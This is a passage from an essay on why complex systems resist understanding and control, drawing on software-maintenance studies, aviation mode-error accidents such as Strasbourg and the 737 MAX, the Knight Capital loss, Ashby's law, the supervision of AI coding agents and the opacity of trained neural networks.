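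When separate organisations own the parts of a system, nobody has the authority to inspect them all. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes and shares worth tens of dollars traded for one cent. The index recovered most of the loss within minutes. The official report traced the crash to an unusually urgent sale of $4.1 billion of futures, to which automated trading programs reacted by buying and selling rapidly. The programs' interaction created conditions that none of their owners or developers had foreseen, and Sommerville and colleagues stress that the crash was not caused by a bug in any of the programs.

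They conclude that dividing a system into parts works well when one organisation controls all of it, and fails when the relationships between the parts keep changing. In their view, nobody can fully understand or predict such a collection of systems. The crash is better evidence that these systems can't be predicted than that they can't be understood, since investigators did explain it. But they needed five months to explain ten minutes of trading, too late for anyone to use the explanation to stop the crash.

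### Naur's theory in the programmer's head

Even good modules and full documentation leave out part of what the original programmers know. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this missing part matters most. He thought that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program text is secondary. In this sense of the word, which Naur took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

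According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program has three abilities that documentation cannot fully replace: she can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, say why the part is written as it is, and see how best to fit in a change. The software governor described earlier restores the fuel when the engine drops below 98 revolutions a minute. The code contains the number but not the reason for it. Its author may have chosen 98 because the valve wears out if it moves too often, and an engineer who doesn't know this could ruin the valve by raising the limit to 99.5. A comment could record this reason, but no author can predict every question that a later engineer will need to ask.

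In one of Naur's two cases from practice, a group set out to extend another group's successful compiler for a different computer. The newcomers had the annotated program, extensive design notes and personal advice from the original group. They still proposed several major changes that would have spoiled the design and that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length. The original group spotted these problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without the original group's advice, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

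The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored factory production. Programmers who had worked on it since the design stage diagnosed faults from memory and from the annotated program. They could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

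Neither case was a controlled comparison, and the experts' years of practice would have helped them however good the documentation was. But the cases do show that competent, motivated people can read a full description of a program and still miss how it is meant to work.

Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program can run for years and give useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when they ask for a change that nobody can make sensibly. He considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

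To keep a system working, a new team does not need the exact theory that its predecessors had, only one good enough to make safe changes. Scotland's largest telescope, the James Gregory Telescope in St Andrews, is more than fifty years old, and documentation of its many modifications survives only in scattered fragments. The Eurozine essay reports that a retired computer scientist, Roger Stapleton, worked out the different layers of its technology in his spare time. His knowledge keeps the telescope running, but it now depends largely on one person.

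### Measuring the time and the losses

If programmers have to keep rebuilding their understanding, doing so should take up much of their working day. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues tested this at two Chinese outsourcing companies. They used software to record what 78 professional developers did across all their applications for two weeks, a total of 3,148 working hours. They sorted the time into navigation, editing, comprehension and other activities. Comprehension included reading code, inspecting a paused program and reading tutorials on the web.

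The developers spent about 58% of their time trying to understand the software. Senior developers spent a smaller share than junior ones, and the share was higher on projects already in service than on those still in development. Earlier studies had reported 35% and 70%, but with only 10 and 18 participants, most of them students.

The exact figure depends on how Xia and colleagues classified the recordings, since a mouse drifting over code may not mean that someone is reading it. The participants were also volunteers. The researchers invited 410 developers, 83 agreed, and the analysis excluded five whose hours were unusual. One of the five had just joined his project and worked 96 hours in the two weeks to get to know it. The study measured only time, so it does not show how well anyone understood the code afterwards.

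Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, measured the knowledge that projects lose when people leave. They used the history of the Chrome browser and of a project at the telecommunications company Avaya to work out, for each quarter, who had written each line of code. They counted a file as abandoned once at least 90% of its owners had left. They then applied methods that banks use to estimate their possible losses on a bad day.

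Losses at Avaya were uneven. By this measure, the average loss was 209 and the median 130, but the worst 5% started at 642 and averaged 797. A manager who plans for the average departure will be unprepared for a loss three or four times as large.

Having written a line of code is only a rough sign of understanding it. Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, point out that a departing developer's knowledge is lost if the remaining developers do not understand the design decisions behind the code. A colleague who reviewed every change to a file may understand it fully without having written any of it, and an author may have forgotten code from years ago.

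Some projects depend on very few people. A project's "truck factor" is the number of developers who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project is in danger. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) cites a 2019 finding that most open-source projects do not survive when these key developers leave and nobody replaces them. This is partly true by definition, since a project that attracts no new developers has nobody to continue it.

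### Code that nobody wrote by hand

Naur assumed that people who write a program come to understand it as they go. Programmers who delegate the writing to an AI model can get a working program without understanding it.

A 2026 rewrite of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how large a program can be. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described how he moved about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. If the new version is about as long as the old one, an engineer reading ten hours a day would have had to read 81 lines a minute to see all of it once in those 11 days.

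GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent, an AI programming assistant, in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust, which works out to more than 7,000 lines a day. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer did most of the work with the backing of a team. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

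In these projects, engineers replaced large systems outright, which counts against Weizenbaum's claim that such systems can only grow. The projects challenge Naur less, because a rewrite can keep the old design. People who understood Bun in Zig already know much of what the Rust version is for and how it fits together. When an AI model writes a program from a short description, nobody starts with that kind of understanding.

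Experiments give some idea of how much people learn about code they delegate. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz right afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

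Within the AI group, people who handed the whole task to the assistant tended to score badly, while those who asked it to explain the code or the ideas behind it did much better. But the participants chose their own approach, and the more curious ones might have scored well anyway.

In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025) had eighteen graduate students add features to an older program, with and without GitHub Copilot. The students worked faster with Copilot and their code passed more tests, but they understood the program no better. Their comprehension scores also showed no correlation with how well they did the tasks.

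One experiment found less understanding with AI help, and the other found no difference. Both were small and covered short tasks, and AI tools have improved since. Neither tested what happens when a team maintains delegated code for years, which is where Naur would expect trouble. Still, the results suggest that passing tests is poor evidence that the person who submitted the code understands it.

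### AI models as readers of old code

AI tools can also help people regain a lost understanding of a system. Naur advised against reviving dead programs because building a theory to fit an existing text was difficult, frustrating and slow. A model can read hundreds of thousands of lines of code, find every place that uses a particular value, and explain an unfamiliar programming language. It can also answer a newcomer's questions long after the original programmers have left. If developers spend more than half their time understanding code, even a modest improvement in comprehension would save more work than faster typing.

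The Bun rewrite is evidence that models can extract a great deal from program text, since the new version had to reproduce what half a million lines of the old one did. Programmers can also check much of a model's explanation of a program. For example, they can check whether the governor restores the fuel below 98 by looking up the line or running the program at 97 and 99. If someone has written a specification, a model can produce a machine-checked proof that the code meets it, so people can rely on that property without reading all the code.

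Reasons that nobody wrote down are harder to recover. A model can find the number 98 and suggest plausible explanations for it, but if only an engineer remembered the worn valve, those explanations are guesses. A guess may be more dangerous than no explanation, because it reads just like an explanation based on evidence. Teams that use AI to write code can avoid some of this loss by recording their instructions to the model and their reasons for accepting or rejecting its designs. They can also check whether anyone still understands the program by asking the people responsible to predict what else a small change will affect before they run it.

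## Supervising a running system with hidden modes and little time

The operator of a running system has to rely on what she knows at that moment, whereas a programmer who doesn't understand a program can stop it and spend days reading the code. The operator must know what state the system is in, predict what it will do next, and act before harm is done. If she fails at any of these, she can lose control of the system even when it is working as its designers intended.

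### The wrong mode near Strasbourg

A mode is a state, such as Caps Lock, that changes what the same input or command will do. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a mode error as acting in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. A tester with enough time can often work out a machine's state from its outputs, but a pilot has to read it from a display while doing several other things.

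On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 carrying 96 people hit a mountain near Strasbourg at night, in cloud, killing 87 of them. Its autopilot had two modes for controlling a descent. In one the pilot entered a vertical speed, and in the other an angle. Both values were set with the same knob and shown in the same small window, and the pilot switched modes with a push-button. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". A label near the number showed the mode.

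The main source is the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The Commission found that the descent began at the correct distance from the airport, but at 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800. It saw no sign of a fault in the autopilot's control unit and concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical-speed mode until the impact.

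The Commission of Investigation could not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. It thought it "quite probable" that the captain had failed to change the mode or had set the wrong number, and "very improbable" that the control unit had failed. The captain had mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees while preparing for the approach, which fits a mode error well.

The push-button also changed how the autopilot steered. The airline's procedure required pilots to press it before flying the leg away from the airport. On this flight, a controller guided the aircraft by radar instead, and pilots normally follow a controller's headings in the mode that goes with vertical speed. The instruction to switch therefore applied only when the radar guidance ended, about a minute before the descent.

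Within 15 seconds of receiving clearance for the final approach, the captain asked for more flap, changed heading and started the descent, while the co-pilot was still setting the flaps. Both men then concentrated on lining up with the runway. The captain noticed the rising airspeed and extended the airbrakes, which addressed one effect of the dive but not its cause. The aircraft struck the mountain about 45 seconds after the descent began.

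Even when they had little to do, the pilots had also skipped many of the spoken checks their airline required. But the Commission of Investigation thought such lapses could recur however well airlines trained their crews, so it recommended a display that nobody could misread. Airbus later added two zeros, so the same vertical speed now appears as "-3300". Flight International reported that a court acquitted Airbus's former chief engineer of charges over the design.

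Three years after the accident, *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested how readily other pilots would notice the suspected error. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On the fourth approach, the experimenter who was entering their commands secretly selected a descent of 3,200 feet a minute instead of an angle of 3.2 degrees. One pilot noticed at once, and another took over after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took over after about 2,800 feet, which would have been too late at Strasbourg, and four hit the ground.

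All twelve pilots were concerned about the rapid descent, but only the one who noticed at once realized that the wrong mode was selected. Some of the others asked for airbrakes or a shallower angle, much as the Strasbourg captain had reacted to the speed. None of them had flown an A320, and the researchers had misled them about the purpose of the test, so the failure rate may not apply to experienced A320 crews. But the result shows that pilots can see something is wrong and still not find the cause in time. Real crews had already made the same error near Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990, and recovered.

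### Automation surprises

A pilot has to know both the current mode and what the system will do next. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) calls it an "automation surprise" when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediate command, the crew has an incomplete picture of how it works, and the display shows little of what it is doing. Crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's movement instead of the display, which leaves less time to recover.

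Sarter and Woods measured these gaps with 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had considerable experience flying this type of aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers introduced unusual events and asked questions. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route. Many more had trouble with the following.

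| Task or question | Pilots with a wrong or incomplete answer, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode once it is guiding the landing | 17 |
| Explain how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 15 |
| Give the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 15 |
| Say what happens if vertical-speed mode demands too steep a climb | 11 |
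| Select a lower altitude before engaging approach mode | 8 |

The take-off question shows how a hidden change of mode can mislead a pilot. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the engines towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots and lets go, they move forward again unless he has disconnected the automatic system. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where he puts them. Pulling them back alone therefore stops the engines from accelerating above 64 knots but not below, although the pilot has changed no setting in between. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection, and one of the four who included it did so only because he thought it was standard procedure.

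When Sarter and Woods cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice. The main sign was that symbols disappeared from a display they were looking at. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The results show that years of routine flying can leave such gaps undiscovered, but they do not measure how often pilots make these mistakes in service, because the researchers chose events that would expose the gaps.

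### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to deal with an automatic function that most of them did not know existed and that Boeing had left out of their manual. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors. A pilot could stop it with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the sensor reading was still high.

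Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee established from the flight recorder that the sensor read about 21 degrees too high and that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The investigators traced the false reading to a repair shop's calibration error. They partly inferred this, and supported the inference by showing how the shop's equipment could introduce such an error.

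The previous evening, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, a response the next crew did not find.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Boeing had already told pilots to switch off the stabiliser motor, and the crew did so. But by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser's hand wheel. The flight recorder shows that the motor later ran again and MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again. Investigators inferred that the crew had switched the motor back on.

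Investigators agreed that MCAS had acted on a false reading, but disagreed about what caused the reading. In their 2022 final report, Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault present since manufacture, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. The NTSB also wanted the report to say more about how the crew had managed the plane's speed.

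In 2019 the NTSB criticised the way Boeing tested pilots' reactions. Boeing simulated the unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but not the other warnings a failed sensor would set off, including a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings. Real crews had to pick out the important problem while all of these happened at once. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time they give a high reading, and cannot push the nose down further than a pilot can correct with the control column.

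### Bainbridge's ironies and Norman's reply

Operators are often put in charge of automation because it might fail. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is difficult. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever tasks designers do not know how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of tasks, including taking over when something goes wrong.

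Taking over from the automation requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move an industrial plant smoothly to a new setting, but one who has spent years watching the automation may overshoot and make the plant swing back and forth. He also has to take over in abnormal conditions, when he needs more skill than usual.

The operator also needs up-to-date knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly does not have that time.

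Operators cannot reliably supervise automation just by watching it. Experiments show that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone must notice if the alarm fails. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, although the company may have bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

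Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) provides evidence of the loss of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. The doctors still performed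 every examination themselves, which gave them more practice than operators who only watch a system.

In *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman attributed the trouble automation caused to poor feedback rather than too much automation. One of his examples was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in an engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. The crew had not realised how much it was correcting, and the aircraft rolled and fell more than 30,000 feet before they recovered. Norman argued that a human co-pilot would have mentioned having to correct more and more.

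Bainbridge had already written that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by cancelling out its early signs, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Norman's remedy, better feedback, would help with such slow failures and with MCAS, which gave pilots no indication of its own. But it does not restore a lost skill, and it helps little when a failure takes only seconds.

### When the machine is faster

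Whether an operator can prevent harm depends on a simple condition:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until the harm is done

Norbert Wiener argued in 1960 that even if people could eventually understand any machine they build, their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant" because the machine runs too fast. He concluded that if a machine acts too quickly for anyone to intervene, people must be quite sure before they start it that its purpose is the one they want.

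This delay was expensive for the trading firm Knight Capital. A 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the case. Knight's program for sending orders to stock exchanges still contained an old function, Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg bought and sold shares until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 they wrote a new function and reused the flag (a stored yes-or-no value) that had once switched Power Peg on.

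| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs the new program on seven of eight servers and misses the last one. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins sending staff emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before trading opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | Trading opens. Orders carrying the flag reach the eighth server and start Power Peg, which cannot tell when an order is complete. |
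| During the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the system is trading. They remove the new program from the other seven servers, which starts Power Peg there too. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders. |

By then the system had turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

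The servers were in effect in different modes, because the same flag started the new function on seven of them and Power Peg on the eighth. Removing the new program would have made sense if the program had been the cause, but the staff had misdiagnosed the system's state, and removing it made matters worse. Emails that could have warned them began arriving 89 minutes before trading opened, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

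An automatic limit would have removed the need for a quick diagnosis. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop trading. The system built up positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At that average rate, it would have passed the limit in about a second.

Bainbridge had drawn the same conclusion about industrial plants. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. She wrote that if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

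### Making the state easier to know

The simplest way to prevent mode errors is to have fewer modes. The 737-300 gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude, and they had to learn how each worked and how to switch between them. The Strasbourg report mentions airlines that banned the descent-angle mode instead of teaching pilots to use it, and training managers told Woods and Sarter that their airlines avoided certain features. These decisions show that airlines found extra modes burdensome, but nobody measured how many errors the bans prevented.

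Better displays can help where the modes are necessary. After Strasbourg, the display showed "-3300" in one mode and "-3.3" in the other, so a pilot could spot the wrong mode without reading a separate label. This removes one likely source of confusion, though a pilot who does not look at the window can still miss the mistake.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to check whether a display and a manual give operators enough information. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002) describes both the machine and the operator's understanding of it as sets of states and transitions. A computer can then run the two descriptions side by side and look for any sequence of events after which they differ on something that matters to the task.

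Eleven of Sarter and Woods's pilots could not answer the question about steep climbs. A pilot might believe that vertical-speed mode stays on until he selects another.

| Event | Machine's mode | Mode the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | vertical speed |
| Climb becomes too steep to keep a safe airspeed | level change | vertical speed |

The comparison reveals the mismatch in the second row before anyone flies the aircraft. Designers can then remove the automatic change, make it more visible or explain it in training.

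Like other formal proofs, the method is limited by its dependence on the descriptions that people supply. It can show that a display gives a pilot enough information to know the mode, but not that the pilot will read it. The A320's original display did show which descent mode was active, so it could have passed such a check.

### Automatic warnings and limits

Some safety systems work without identifying the cause of the danger. A ground proximity warning system uses measurements such as height and speed to alert a crew that is about to fly into the ground. It might have warned the Strasbourg pilots to climb, though it would not have shown them that they were in the wrong mode.

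The FAA's figures suggest that these warnings work. In the five years before the United States began requiring them in 1975, large commercial aircraft flew into the ground under control an average of 2.8 times a year. There were no such accidents in 1975, two in 1976, two in 1977 and one in 1978, then none for several years. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other safety improvements may have contributed. In a confidential reporting scheme, crews described 64 warnings between 1983 and 1991, and in at least 35 cases they said the warning had prevented an accident.

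Air Inter, which operated the Strasbourg aircraft, had tested an early version of the equipment in 1976 and 1977 and rejected it because it gave too many false alarms. The false alarms were a real drawback because crews learn to ignore a system that often warns them for no reason. Manufacturers later improved the equipment, and the United States adjusted its air traffic procedures to suit it.

Automatic limits that take action are riskier than warnings, because they can act on false information. MCAS was meant to keep the aircraft within safe limits, but it caused two crashes when its sensor gave a false reading. A limit on Knight's trading would have been less risky, because the firm could safely stop trading, even if it lost some business. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers have to limit what the automatic protection can do, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS.

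### How many responses control requires

Even an operator with perfect information and plenty of time needs a suitable response to each disturbance. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses the operator needs.

Suppose four loads would change an engine's speed by −30, −10, +10 or +30 revolutions a minute. The operator can add fuel, which raises the speed by 20, or cut fuel, which lowers it by 20. The table gives the final change in speed for each combination.

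| Effect of the load | Add fuel | Cut fuel |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | **−10** | −50 |
| −10 | **+10** | −30 |
| +10 | +30 | **−10** |
| +30 | +50 | **+10** |

If the operator always chooses the entry in bold, the final change is either −10 or +10. She cannot reduce the number of possible results below two. No number appears twice in the same column, so each response produces a given result for at most one load, and two responses can produce it for at most two of the four loads. With four responses (+30, +10, −10 and −30), she could bring the change to zero every time.

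Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this:

number of possible results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The law proves that an operator with too few responses cannot hold a system to a single result, however skilled she is. It does not rule out people controlling computers with billions of states, because it assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different results. This is often untrue. An emergency stop turns thousands of different faults into the same result, a stopped machine. Many differences between internal states also have no effect on anything the operator cares about.

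The law sets a minimum, and meeting it does not guarantee control. On the night before the Lion Air crash, the crew countered MCAS by turning off the motor. The next crew had the same switches but did not know that they needed to use them.

Mark Burgess, who developed the system administration tool CFEngine, argued in *Needles in the Craystack* (;login:, 2001) that people can regulate computers but never fully control them. Users, networks and other programs disturb a computer in far more ways than anyone can anticipate, so its behaviour is "more intricate than any set of controlling commands we can practically build". He compared seeking complete control to trying to control the weather, and recommended measuring a system continuously and correcting it when it drifts.

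His argument is persuasive for a computer connected to an unpredictable world, where an administrator cannot write a command for every event. But it goes too far if it means that nobody can guarantee anything about such a computer. Someone can prove that a small program will never exceed a limit, whatever inputs it receives, and leave the rest of its behaviour to regulation. Regulation also has to be fast enough. Checking a server's settings every few minutes may be fine for routine administration, but Knight lost tens of millions of dollars in that time.

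People who supervise AI programming agents are already moving from control towards regulation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they were still paying attention. The figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. Someone who steps in only occasionally also has to work out what the agent has done before deciding how to correct it.

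## Trained neural networks, whose numbers are visible but hard to read

Claude Code and similar agents run on trained models. The developers of a model can print out every number that training has set, but nobody can use these numbers to predict what the model will do in a new situation, the way an engineer can predict a governor's behavior from its table. Trained models are harder to read than ordinary software even though most of what happens inside them is continuous, so a system can be hard to understand without being discrete.

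### How training sets the numbers

Most trained models are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into zero. Developers choose the number of neurons and how they connect, and training sets the weights.

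Training needs a loss function, which measures how far the network's answer is from the right one. It then adjusts each weight a little to reduce the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the rule for one step, which in words is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and the learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and outputs w × x for an input x. The correct output for the input 2 is 6, but w starts at 2, so the network outputs 4. The loss, here the squared error, is (4 − 6)² = 4. The slope is 2 × 2 × (4 − 6) = −8, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the new weight is 2 − 0.05 × (−8) = 2.4. The output rises to 4.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. After another step the weight is 2.64 and the loss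 is about 0.52. With further steps the weight approaches 3, although nobody programmed the network to multiply by 3.

This works because the loss is continuous and its slope shows which way to change the weight. If the loss were 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for the right one, moving the weight from 2 to 2.4 would leave the loss at 1, and the algorithm would have no slope to follow. Programmers cannot adjust the instructions of ordinary software this way, because there is nothing halfway between one instruction and another.

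The resulting weights can't be read as a specification, because a weight usually has no meaning on its own. If one neuron doubles a positive number and the next triples it, weights of 1 and 6 would give the same result as 2 and 3. In the software governor, the number 98 is a speed, and an engineer can ask its author why they chose it. A large network has billions of weights, and an engineer can't ask anyone why they have the values they do, because no programmer chose them.

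### Where the jumps return

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities change smoothly as the weights change, but the choice jumps from one token to another. Suppose a model that handles insurance claims gives "approve" a probability of 50.1% and "refuse" 49.9%. If it always picks the likelier token, a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses the decision, and the new word affects everything the model writes afterwards. Many systems instead pick at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

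Agents also take discrete actions. An agent either deletes a file or leaves it alone.

The input to a language model is also discrete. Replacing one word in a question is not an arbitrarily small change, so continuity does not guarantee a similar answer. A tester who gets a correct answer to one wording therefore still needs evidence about the others.

### Right once but not every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how reliably models answer easy questions. They wrote 136 families of four questions. The questions in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as names or the layout of a picture. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all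 four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86% of the families. Among these four models, the gap widens as single-try accuracy falls.

| Model | One answer correct | Four answers to the same question all correct | All 16 answers in a family correct |
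|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The best models do better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, so repeating the question would not fix it.

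Mistakes cluster only weakly by family, a set of four related questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of the questions correctly all four times. If its success on each question were independent of its success on the related ones, it would get 0.938^4, or 77.4%, of the families entirely right. It got 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but models rarely failed the other three. A tester who had tried one of those three would have had little warning of the failures on the fourth.

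Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, so these figures overstate how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and models were more consistent on text. People answered 90.8% of the questions correctly when they tried one from each family, and their mistakes were mostly on different kinds of question from the models' mistakes. Nobody tested whether people would get all 16 answers right.

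### Full access without understanding

Unlike an inspector who cannot see the code of a sealed product, the developers of a neural network have full access to it. Stein and Raidl point out that developers have the training algorithm, the data, the starting weights and a record of every change. But developers do not know which patterns in the world the trained network relies on (prediction opacity), or understand how its weights develop during training (learning opacity).

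Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties of training. The first is sensitivity to the starting weights, which developers draw at random from a distribution they choose. In one experiment, a network learned its task with one distribution but failed to settle on a solution with another that differed in a single parameter. In another, the choice of distribution changed the error on new data by up to 12%.

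The weights also affect one another, because the slope for each weight depends on all the others, and they all change at every training step. Researchers have not found a useful formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop, so they mostly train the network and observe what happens.

Finally, training is sensitive to the data and to the order in which the network receives them. Researchers altered one training image so slightly that a person could not see the difference. The network trained with the altered image gave different answers for 16 of 30 test images.

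Developers know a network's current state and the rule for the next one, but they cannot say even roughly where the process will end without running it. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a network without the properties that cause it would no longer learn in the same way. They suspect that trying to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream", except by building networks that are interpretable from the start.

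Stein and Raidl's argument is stronger for the learning process than for the trained network. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and researchers can study what the network does with them without knowing how training produced them. Stein and Raidl also suggest that a coarser description, which leaves out individual weights, might be easier to understand.

Philosophers often distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that large trained models are both. In practice, the models have too many connections for anyone to examine, and developers may replace a model before anyone finishes reviewing it. In principle, a model's layers may have no meaning that a person could identify. The practical claim is easy to accept, but the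 claim about principle needs more support. It is not a theorem like Rice's, and researchers have already identified what some of the activity inside these models means.

### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, describes one of the best-known methods for doing this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time.

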